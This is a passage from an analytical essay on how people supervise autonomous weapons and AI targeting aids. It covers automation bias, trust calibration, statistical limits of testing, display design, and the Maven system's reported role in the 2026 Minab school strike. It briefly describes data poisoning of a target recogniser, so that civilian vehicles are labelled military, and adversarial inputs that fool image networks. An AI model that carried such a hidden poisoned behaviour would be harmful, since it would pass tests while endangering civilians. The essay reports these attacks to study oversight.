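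Wood and Rebera nevertheless think that people can use an opaque system responsibly if they have good judgement and minimal knowledge of what it does. They describe a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. The guard doesn't need to know why the software made the mistake. But this works because the guard has the video. An air defence operator with the same good judgement, who sees only a symbol and a label, has much less information to judge by.

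Supervisors therefore need above all to predict what the weapon will do, but they need some understanding of how it works to predict well in situations that nobody has tested. The most useful thing to know is what evidence the weapon uses, which doesn't require following the computer's calculations. A sailor who knows that a gun identifies targets by speed and heading can predict that it may fire at a fast friendly drone returning to the ship, even if no such drone existed when the navy tested the gun. An operator who knows what evidence the weapon used can also choose an independent check, such as radioing the pilot when the weapon has labeled an aircraft from its radar track.

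### Is a good record enough?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Evidence that the drugs helped justified using them. By the same reasoning, a weapon that has picked the right targets in thousands of trials needs no further explanation. Insisting on one could do harm if it led an army to buy a weapon that was easier to explain but made more mistakes. Surgeons made a similar mistake when, for many years, they preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible from women with cancer because of a plausible theory that clinical trials later disproved.

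This is a good argument against requiring an explanation for every output, but not against requiring the supervisor to know about the weapon. A medicine comes with a dose, a list of known side effects and a warning about who should not take it, and the doctor can examine the patient. A supervisor similarly needs to know the weapon's operating limits and usual errors, and to have a view of the present situation.

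A record also holds only for conditions like those in which it was collected. A neural network trained on hospital records once rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. The records were correct, but the asthma patients had survived more often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care for extra treatment. If a hospital had used the ratings to send those patients home, the pattern would no longer have held, and some of them would have died.

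A weapon's average error rate can be much lower than its error rate in particular conditions. If a target recogniser made 60 errors in 9,900 trials in clear weather and 40 errors in 100 trials in snow, its overall record would be 100 errors in 10,000 trials, or 1%. In a winter campaign, it could be wrong 40% of the time.

An enemy who learned this would attack in the snow. Bacteria adapt too, by evolving resistance to antibiotics, but they don't study the hospital's procedures and plan around them. ARI describes research in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made an image recogniser identify it as a speed limit sign. It also warns of "data poisoning", in which an enemy tampers with the training images so that the system learns to misidentify, for example, civilian vehicles as military ones. The system could then pass its tests and still misidentify the objects the enemy had chosen.

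Spazian and colleagues call a related problem the "known unknowns" paradox. Autonomous systems are known to fail sometimes, so some harm is foreseeable even if the particular failure is not. A good record should therefore make a supervisor more confident in familiar conditions, but the supervisor also needs to notice when conditions become unfamiliar. That may not happen often on a warship in the open sea, with the same radar and the same kinds of missile for years, but it will happen much more often to a drone searching a city.

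### The target a person means and the test a machine applies

People usually intend something that no sensor can measure directly. The crew of a Harpy wants to destroy a radar that threatens its own side's pilots, but the Harpy can only detect a certain kind of radio signal. Most of the time, the signal comes from such a radar. But the Harpy would miss its intended target if the enemy switched the radar off, and it would hit an unintended one if a civilian or friendly radar sent out a similar signal. Both errors can happen without any part of the Harpy malfunctioning.

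Better sensors would not always close this gap. Devitt retells a story from Scharre's time with a sniper team in Afghanistan. A young girl with a herd of goats walked round the team's position and reported it to the Taliban by radio. The law of war may have allowed the soldiers to shoot her, but they did not treat her as a target. A weapon set to attack anyone who reports the team's position could have identified her behaviour perfectly and killed her. The attack might have been lawful, but it would have been an unintended engagement because none of the soldiers meant to shoot a child.

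The programmers could add an exception for children, but another case would soon need another exception. Wood and Rebera argue that this kind of judgement cannot be turned into rules, because if it could, somebody would probably have put the rules into the machine already. That argument is weak, since engineers leave out many things they could include, as the Patriot's makers did when they showed crews less than they could have. The argument also does not rule out a machine learning such judgement from examples. Still, a gun that selects targets by speed and heading has no information about whether its target is a child, so today the supervisor has to supply the judgement.

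How closely the weapon's targeting must match a person's intentions depends on where it operates. A test based on speed and path is good enough for a weapon that shoots down mortar rounds, because hardly anything harmless flies like one. A similar test near an airport would be dangerous. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes "last mile" weapons that make the final choice of target, but only within highly specific settings that people chose beforehand. If the settings confine a drone to one field where its crew has just seen three enemy tanks, attacking any tank there is nearly the same as attacking the tanks the crew intends.

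Puscas reports that some designers want people and AI to work as teammates with a shared goal. But a "shared understanding" between a person and a weapon may be no more than a match between what the person wants and what the weapon does. Devitt distinguishes such a match from control by imagining an arrow with automatic stabilisers. If a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, it corrects its own flight towards the archer's target. The archer no longer controls the arrow, but it still does what the archer intended.

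A belief can also be true by luck. In another of Devitt's examples, an enemy feeds false data to a soldier in a tank, showing civilians in front of a building. By coincidence, civilians really are there. The soldier's belief is true and well founded, but the soldier would have believed the same thing if no one had been there. Devitt applies a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false.

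The same test works for weapons. Suppose a drone is meant to attack enemy trucks, and for a month it attacks nothing else, because only enemy trucks use the road it watches. Then a bus comes down the road. If the drone attacks the bus, it was never distinguishing trucks from buses, and its record was perfect only because no other vehicles had come by. A supervisor needs the drone's choices to keep matching its crew's intentions when circumstances change like this. That takes more than a good record, but it does not require the machine to understand anything.

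Two people can understand each other better than a person and a weapon can. The snipers knew what their rules were for, so they could see when following them would be wrong, and a soldier who is unsure can ask. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes how American policy tried to give weapons a simple version of this. Under the 2012 directive, a weapon should seek more human input or stop if it cannot complete an engagement in line with its operators' intentions. This helps when the weapon can detect a problem, such as two sensors disagreeing, but not when it makes a mistake without detecting one. When the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile, the track met its criteria, so there was no problem to detect. In practice, then, nearly all the understanding has to come from the supervisor, who must know when the weapon's behavior will not match their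 intentions.

### Errors that people do not expect

Engineers can write down the test that a gun like the Phalanx applies, but not the test applied by a weapon that recognises targets with a neural network, a program that learns from examples. The developers give the network many labelled images, and a procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Nobody specifies which features identify a tank. The network may learn to use the shape of the turret, but if most of the tanks in the images stand on bare earth, it may also learn to use the bare earth. Both will improve its score in training, and engineers can't tell which it relies on by reading the internal numbers.

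When such a network receives an image unlike any in its training, it normally still gives one of the labels it has learned. Its confidence score mostly reflects how much better that label fits than the others, so a high score isn't a reliable sign that the object is familiar. In a 2015 study that Scharre describes, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed networks images that looked to people like static or wavy lines. The networks labelled them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. The researchers had made these images to fool the networks, so the study is weak evidence of how often such errors happen by chance. Scharre was worried that these errors are so alien to people. An operator can guess that a tired sentry might mistake a tractor for a tank, but would not think to guard against a network mistaking static for an object.

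Image recognition has improved greatly since 2015, so a mistake that one network made then does not show what a newer one would do. But it is still hard to know a network's errors in advance. Wood and Rebera argued in July 2026 that users of an opaque system may be unable to tell which mistakes are possible, and so cannot set limits to prevent them. ARI makes a similar case, and expects a targeting system to give confident wrong answers when an army moves it to a new region. Its best evidence is Maven's trouble in Ukraine, a single case that involved people fleeing a war rather than targets. ARI also mentions targeting errors in the 2026 American campaign against Iran, where Maven helped to produce targets, but this does not show whether the software, the intelligence or the people were at fault.

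Older weapons can be opaque to their crews too. The Patriot system used in 2003 followed rules written by people, so an engineer could in principle trace an error afterwards. This did little to help the crew, because nobody had told their instructors about the system's known misclassifications. With a machine-learning system, even the developers might not know what it misclassifies.

Software that explains a network's answers is of limited help. Wood describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a program highlighted the parts of a dog photograph that had led a network to its answer. The highlighted areas for "Siberian husky" looked much the same as those for "transverse flute". A supervisor who saw only the husky picture might find it convincing because it highlights the dog, but it would be just as convincing if the answer were wrong.

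A supervisor can often spot a network's strange errors at a glance. A person wouldn't mistake a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. A person and a network that fail on different images work well together, provided the person sees the image and not just the label "tank, 99%". Checking the image is harder with radar and infrared sensors, whose raw signals mean little to most people. A good decoy, such as an inflatable tank, may fool both the network and the person, who would then need evidence other than the picture.

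## Trusting the system too much or too little

A supervisor may have good evidence that the machine has misidentified a target and still let the weapon fire. People misjudge machines in several ways, and each tends to lead to a different mistake.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. An operator with this bias wrongly accepts the label "missile" for a track moving slowly along an airliner's route. Complacency means checking a machine less because it usually works, and it typically leads people to miss silent failures. If a radar stops detecting low-flying objects, nothing appears on the screen, and a complacent operator assumes that nothing is there. Under-trust, which researchers also call algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's output when it should be trusted. After a week of false alarms, an operator may override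 a correct warning and let a real missile through.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, whose Georgetown study compared the Patriot with Aegis, treat automation bias and complacency as one problem that leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction, and an error of omission when they fail to act because no alarm sounded. The difference matters for supervisors because they can at least question a wrong label.

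The Army had taught Patriot crews to trust their software, and they had about a minute to question it. But more time alone does not eliminate automation bias. In the British Post Office scandal, another of the Georgetown study's examples, a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. The Post Office did not have to decide within seconds, yet it found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the computer was wrong.

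The Vincennes is a common example of under-trust, since its Aegis system recorded a climbing airliner while the crew believed it was a diving fighter. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the crew as rejecting the system's correct output. But Fogarty's investigation suggests that several of the crew acted on what colleagues called out and may never have read the altitude on the small display, in which case they could not have distrusted it.

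Commanders can also build under-trust into a weapon's settings. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, imagines an American destroyer in the South China Sea whose Aegis system may not fire without an operator's permission. The crew has less than five seconds to respond to supersonic missiles, which hit before anyone can act. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, argues that such rules wrongly assume that there will be time to decide and that human judgement is better than the machine's. The scene is fictional and can't show how often this would happen, but the deaths on the Stark in 1987 show that holding fire can be fatal. There is also a good reason to require permission in peacetime, when a larger share of the system's alarms will be false.

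### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. An overall accuracy figure isn't enough to calibrate trust, because accuracy can vary with conditions. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30%, so an analyst who expected 60% everywhere would have overestimated its accuracy in fog by a factor of more than two. Maven may well have improved since then.

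An analyst who knows how accurate the system is in the current weather can still approve the wrong targets. If 60 of 100 recommendations are right and the analyst accepts 60 at random, about 36 of the approved targets will be correct and 24 will be wrong. Another analyst might accept exactly the 60 correct ones. Both accept 60%, so both seem to trust the system to the right degree, but only the second rejects every wrong target. To do that, an analyst needs evidence about each target.

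Making a machine more accurate can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The more accurate machine can still be safer, even if its supervisor contributes very little. Suppose a machine is wrong in 1% of its decisions and its supervisor catches half the errors. Errors then get through in 0.5% of decisions. If a better machine is wrong in 0.2% of its decisions and its supervisor catches only a tenth of the errors, they get through in 0.18%.

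### Experiments on bad advice

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) demonstrated both kinds of error in a flight simulation. Some students monitored a set of instruments with a computer aid that was usually right, and others monitored them without one. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those working without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

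Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how much worthless advice can sway people. In the first of two experiments, 135 volunteers took part in a simulated drone campaign. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to recall how it had been marked. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, then agreed or disagreed with them at random. The volunteers could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

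The volunteers reversed their judgement in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed with them, and kept it in 98.8% of cases when the robot agreed. Their first answers had been right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than guessing. Whether the robot was physically present made no difference.

The volunteers kept correct answers somewhat more often than wrong ones. If they had reversed 58.3% of their answers regardless of whether those answers were right, their accuracy would have dropped to about 46%. Those who kept an answer had also been more confident in it from the start (66 on a scale of 100, against 49 for those who switched).

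It is also debatable whether the volunteers trusted the robot too much, given what they knew. The robot told them it was built to process images but could make mistakes, and nobody told them during the task whether any answer was right. A person with a hazy memory of a half-second image could reasonably defer to such a machine. Air defence operators often don't learn at once what they have hit either, so the experiment resembles their situation in that respect. It differs in others, because the volunteers had no training, nothing to check the robot against and no real lives at stake. The researchers say they did not design the task to imitate military targeting. The experiment is good evidence that people without feedback or a second source can fail to notice that advice is random, but the 58.3% figure does not apply to a missile crew.

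### Cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answers. The researchers described the adviser to some participants as highly competent and to others as less so, and this affected how they responded.

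People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make some operators worse at judging it, at least until they learn more.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets were less prone to both automation bias and algorithm aversion, and their trust was better calibrated. There were reasons to expect soldiers to do worse, since armies value speed and officers may know little about how AI works.

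That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training was the cause. The comparison group came from nine countries, while the cadets all came from one academy. The cadets also volunteered, and fewer than half of the 529 invited finished the survey. West Point's lessons on AI may have helped, or the academy may attract people who are harder to sway.

The survey took a median of 12 minutes and asked for a judgement on every image, so it could measure how people respond to wrong advice but not how complacent they become over long stretches when nothing happens. A cadet who resists a bad suggestion in a classroom may also behave differently at the end of a night watch with missiles in the air.

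People may be more sceptical of a system's advice on moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, gave participants advice from either a robot or a human. Those who got the robot's advice often doubted that a program could understand right and wrong, and none of them mentioned following it blindly. But few people would describe their own decision as blind obedience, so their comments are weak evidence of how much the robot influenced them.

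### Explanations, confidence scores and experience

A machine could show its confidence or its reasons to help people tell good advice from bad. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested both in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020). Volunteers used advice from an AI about as accurate as they were to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Confidence scores helped them rely on the AI more when it was likely to be right, but their final decisions did not become more accurate, probably because they had little extra knowledge to draw on when the AI was unsure.

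In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. They did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations of the AI's answers did not increase the benefit. The explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong.

These were desk tasks without danger or time pressure, and a well-designed military display might do better. Still, they are a reason not to assume that operators judge targets better when a screen shows "tank, 91%" and highlights the turret. The number is useful only if the operator can do something different at 60%, such as checking a second sensor or asking for a delay.

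Experience has mixed effects too. In Horowitz and Kahn's results, automation bias was higher among people with a little familiarity and lower among those with a lot. People who use a machine that almost never fails can also learn to stop checking it. The Georgetown study describes this in drivers, who can begin to misuse driver-assistance systems after only a few trips. After testing Autopilot in 2016, Tesla's president wrote that he had missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

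### How much of the decision belongs to the person

An officer may press the button for every attack and still have almost no influence on which attacks take place. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure that influence. They ask how much uncertainty about an outcome remains once the machine's advice is known:

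person's share = H(attack | machine's advice) ÷ H(attack)

H stands for entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For an attack that happens with probability *p*, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when there is a 50% chance of an attack. The top of the fraction is the average uncertainty left after learning what the machine advised. In the model, all of this uncertainty comes from the person, so the share runs from 0 (the advice determines the outcome) to 1 (the advice makes no difference to the outcome).

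Suppose software examines 1,000 buildings and recommends attacking 100 of them. An officer can approve attacks only on those 100, and approves 99. To someone who doesn't know the software's advice, the chance that any given building will be attacked is 9.9%, which gives an entropy of 0.466. To someone who does, there is no uncertainty about the 900 buildings the software left out, and each of the 100 it recommended has a 99% chance of being attacked, which gives an entropy of 0.081. The average over all 1,000 buildings is 0.0081. The officer's share of the original entropy is therefore 0.0081 ÷ 0.466, or 1.7%, although none of the 99 attacks could have gone ahead without the officer's approval.

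| Buildings approved out of 100 recommended | Officer's share |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0% |
| 99 | 1.7% |
| 80 | 18% |
| 50 | 35% |

Even an officer who rejects half the list has only about a third of the influence, because the software has already ruled out the other 900 buildings.

The measure captures an officer's influence but not the quality of their judgement. An officer who tossed a coin for each building would approve about 50 and score about 35%, the same as one who studied every file and rejected 50 for good reasons. If all 100 recommendations were correct, a careful officer would approve them all and score zero, so a low share does not prove automation bias. The person in Douer and Meyer's model is fully rational, knows how reliable the machine is, and should rely on it more as it improves.

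The model also simplifies by assuming stable conditions, leaving out time pressure and, in the weapon example, giving the person and the machine unrelated evidence about each target. It treats a machine that waits for approval the same as one that proceeds unless vetoed, although a tired or distracted person is more likely to let the machine proceed when that requires no action. Douer and Meyer conclude that a person's share is often low even when the person has important functions, and that policies of keeping humans in the loop can therefore mislead. Their calculation supports that conclusion, but finding out whether the person makes attacks safer also requires counting how many wrong recommendations the person rejects.

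### Approving targets in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, which American forces used in their 2026 campaign against Iran, combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. The system is not an autonomous weapon, because it does not launch anything and a person has to approve a strike before it goes ahead.

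Approving a target recommended by a machine is similar to supervising an autonomous weapon, because in both cases a person receives a machine's conclusion and has to find a reason to refuse it. In some ways, an officer deciding whether to approve an attack on a building has the easier job. The building is not a fast-approaching threat, the officer can ask for a new photograph, and no attack happens unless the officer approves it. If people accept bad recommendations even in those conditions, a supervisor with ten seconds and a radar symbol is unlikely to do better.

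A large number of targets can take away much of that advantage. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Michael Kurilla, the previous head of US Central Command, said the command had built a system that could attack over a thousand targets a day "with the capacity to do even more", KTVZ reported. Before the war, an Army unit had used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin.

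If 20 people divided 1,000 targets among themselves and each worked a 12-hour day, they would have about 14 minutes per target. The real figure may have been higher or lower, since Central Command could use more reviewers and prepare many of the first day's targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' time to review a target is "exceedingly small".

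Measuring the reviewers' influence with Douer and Meyer's method would require figures for how many recommendations they rejected and how many possible targets Maven left out, but press accounts of the campaign give neither. A very high approval rate would suggest that the software largely determined the targets, but it would not show whether they were the right ones. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether anyone checks the result afterwards, rather than whether a human or a machine decides. If nobody checks, reviewers get no more feedback than Holbrook's volunteers did.

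Earlier reports about Israel's Lavender system in Gaza raised the same concern. Just Security cites reporting that operators often treated its recommendations as if people had made them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the initial reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender was used at a level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, some of the responsibility shifts from the operator who approved a target to the commander who decided how much error was acceptable.

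Human approval was also a main subject of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses said such approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The five witnesses, including Feldstein, came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. One was from Human Rights Watch, whose briefing for UN talks in June, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), warned that armed forces are rapidly bringing AI into decisions about whom to attack and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians. No witness represented the armed forces or Palantir, the company behind Maven, so the hearing is better evidence of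 critics' fears than of how officers reviewed targets.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Within two weeks, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described preliminary military findings that an American "targeting error" was responsible. The United States has not officially admitted this, but has said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base.

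The best-supported explanation is out-of-date intelligence. China's state broadcaster CCTV (2026), relaying American press reports of the Pentagon inquiry, said that intelligence records had listed the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

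The same reports said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. If so, they made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in the intelligence. Either way, the staff misunderstood what the software would check.

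Another account describes almost the opposite mistake, in which people overrode a correct warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts flagged only the age of a record, while staff expected a further warning if the building itself had changed. The alerts may also have been in a different program from Maven.

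AI's exact role in the Minab strike remains unresolved. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, was stating his own belief, not a finding of the inquiry. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or other software were to blame. It added that Anthropic's language model Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other programs to identify points of interest. The officer leading the inquiry submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent (2026), but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

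People have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after analysts chose the wrong building, and the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. Maven may have made the error in Minab more likely by speeding up the work or giving staff false confidence, but an outdated record and a missed check could have caused it without Maven.

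Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and begun to use more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Whether this would prevent another mistake like the one at Minab depends on which sources the new software checks. It might have identified the school if it had compared each target with recent satellite pictures or with the note analysts made in 2019, but if it had checked only the main database, it would have found the same old entry and confirmed the target.

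## Testing, displays, training and limits on use

Supervisors can learn what a weapon does well and badly from its test results, its display and their own training. None of these covers every situation the weapon might encounter, so commanders also limit where, when and against what it may fire, which reduces what supervisors need to know.

### What a run of successes proves

Testers find a weapon's operating limits by trying it in known conditions and recording where it starts to fail. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) distinguishes verification, which checks that a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that it operates as intended. A Patriot could pass verification by classifying every track that met its criteria as an anti-radiation missile, but fail validation because one of those tracks was a British Tornado.

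Suppose a weapon completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. With a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but the rate could still be just under that. For any large number of trials without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

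| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate the result allows (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 0.005%, or one in 20,000 |

One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and the testers would need more than 470 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

Tests with live missiles are expensive, so there are usually few of them, which puts them near the top of the table. DOT&E's *Patriot*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office for the 2013 fiscal year, describes five flight tests in which the system intercepted four ballistic missiles and three cruise missiles. Seven successes out of seven are consistent with a failure rate as high as 35%. These results also don't show whether the system would have avoided firing at a friendly aircraft.

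The bottom row shows how hard it is to prove that friendly aircraft are safe. In Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. It would take about 60,000 clean encounters to show with the same confidence that a new system does better. An army could collect that many by running the software on ordinary air traffic with the launchers switched off. But most of the aircraft would be airliners on a few fixed routes with working transponders, and hardly any would resemble a jet with a dead transponder descending towards the battery.

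The calculation holds only for conditions like those in the trials, and only if the trials are independent. If testers fly the same target along the same path 300 times, the software will probably produce much the same result each time, so they will learn little more than from the first flight.

Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. If ten features of a situation matter, such as the weather, the target's speed and the amount of jamming, and each has four possible settings, there are more than a million combinations. Testing each once, at one test a minute, day and night, would take about two years. It therefore makes sense to favour common conditions, conditions in which a mistake would be especially harmful, and conditions at the edges of the range, where performance begins to drop.

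Simulations can cover far more combinations, but their results are useful only if they behave like the real system. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* describes 2024 trials of a new radar for the Patriot. The test office decided that the simulation's approval was not valid for that test, so the trials gave no insight into how well the radar works against ballistic missiles.

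Testers can also leave out a situation that has already led to an accident. Twelve years after the Tornado was lost, DOT&E's *Patriot* report for 2015 still listed a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target among the recommendations the Army had yet to carry out. It also recommended tests during exercises with many types of aircraft, and unannounced target launches. If the crew knows when to expect a missile, a test doesn't show how well they cope after hours of boredom.

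### When the software changes

A test result applies to the version tested. In trials in 2013, new Patriot software performed better than the previous version against some threats and worse against others. The details are classified, but a crew that relied on its experience with the old version would have trusted the new one too much in some situations and too little in others.

A software update can mislead a supervisor even if the overall error rate stays the same. Suppose an old version wrongly flags 1% of friendly aircraft as hostile, nearly all of them jets descending to land, and its crews learn to double-check descending tracks. The retrained version also flags 1%, but now most of them are low-flying helicopters. The crews keep double-checking the jets and miss the errors involving helicopters.

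Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that even a small change to the training data can significantly alter a model's behaviour, in ways that are often hard to work out. Developers can repeat the old trials on each retrained version to check whether a known fault has come back, but they will find a new fault this way only if one of those trials happens to trigger it.

A weapon that keeps learning during use has no fixed version to test. Puscas notes that such a system learns different things in different places, so operators cannot train on the exact system they will later supervise. An army can avoid this by freezing the software before each mission and releasing changes only as tested updates, but the weapon then adapts more slowly to the enemy.

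### Certifying a system before buying it

In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require AI systems to pass a certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a model card, a standard document listing its training data and known gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated it, the conditions in which it was likely to perform worse, and its known failures. It would also name uses for which the system was not certified. Analysts using the early version of Maven, for example, could have learned from such a card that none of its training images came from Ukraine.

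ARI argues that by the time a weapon reaches the troops, its makers have already fixed most of what determines whether a person can supervise it. This is a good reason to write the limits down early. The Patriot's instructors could have learned from a card about the misclassifications found in tests, if someone had passed it on. However, a card can list only known failures. The certified version may also differ from the one the troops receive. For example, the new Patriot radars that the Army planned to test in 2026 do not match the version it intends to mass-produce.

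The main drawback of testing and review is delay. Wood and Hamilton write that they can take longer than a developer needs to build the next version. If certification took 12 weeks and a new version came out every four, three newer versions would exist by the time the first was approved. Crews would have to use either an old version or an uncertified one. The delay can also make attacks less accurate, because an old version may not recognise the enemy's latest vehicles or decoys.

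Wood and Hamilton would instead place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. Advisers could catch a defect before developers built several more versions on it. But the companies would decide whether to use their advice, and advisers can't reduce the number of failure-free trials needed to demonstrate a low failure rate. A possible compromise is to certify a system fully once, then run a short, fixed set of trials on each update and repeat the full process only if the results change. That would be faster but would miss some new faults.

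Any such scheme also needs people to check the results, and the Pentagon now has fewer of them. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered its operational test office cut from 94 staff to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He argued that the office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report from Congress's auditors, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. Training can prepare supervisors to watch only for recorded faults, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports the auditors' concern that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented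 shortfalls".

### What the screen should show

The supervisor has no time to look things up during an engagement, so the display has to show whatever has changed since training. The wording in the table is invented.

| Information | Example on the screen | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Operating mode | "Automatic: any ready launcher will fire" | Giving a "ready" order without realising that it means "fire" |
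| Sensor faults | "IFF receiver faulty", beside every "no reply" | Taking an aircraft's silence as a sign of a threat |
| Reason for the label | "Missile: based on speed and dive angle" | Checking the label against the same radar data that produced it |
| Confidence | "Missile 70%, aircraft 30%" | Treating a doubtful label as certain |
| Time left to halt | "Launch in 14 seconds" | Starting a radio call that cannot finish in time |

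Puscas adds that the display should show when the weapon is near the edge of its operating limits and help the operator switch to manual control. Early studies of automated cars suggest that mistakes about which mode the car is in are especially dangerous. Drivers crashed when they believed the car was doing more of the driving than it was.

More information can make a decision worse if it takes too long to read. Suppose an operator has 15 seconds before a launch and needs four seconds to read a track's speed, height and heading. If the display adds an explanation that takes ten seconds to read, the operator has one second left to decide and press the button. Puscas warns that screens designed to explain an AI's reasoning add their own complexity and can therefore weaken human control.

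She distinguishes explanations of what a machine did from a display of what it is doing now. Long explanations are more useful after the engagement, when a crew has time to study why the software got a track wrong so that it can recognise the same error next time. During the engagement, a few words about the evidence are usually enough.

Removing information from a display is also risky. Some researchers told Puscas that a simple screen only hides a system's complexity from its users. On the Gettysburg, a tidy display that left out the IFF fault would have been worse than a cluttered one that included it. A sensible rule is to let operators call up most details, but always to display a fault beside any evidence whose meaning it changes.

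Design can also help with boredom. Puscas describes a British defence ministry suggestion that operators search for particular objects or anomalies, which keeps them more alert than waiting for an alarm. Others have proposed messages that prompt operators to check the system's status. Mica Endsley, an expert Puscas interviewed, thinks operators stay involved only if their tasks are meaningful, so busywork is unlikely to help for long.

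Hawley considers most of the existing guidance for designers to be rules of thumb, and says that designers have to find out what works by watching skilled operators use a prototype in real time. These trials should include broken sensors and false labels, because a display that works well under normal conditions may be useless during a failure, when the supervisor needs it most.

### Training after 2003

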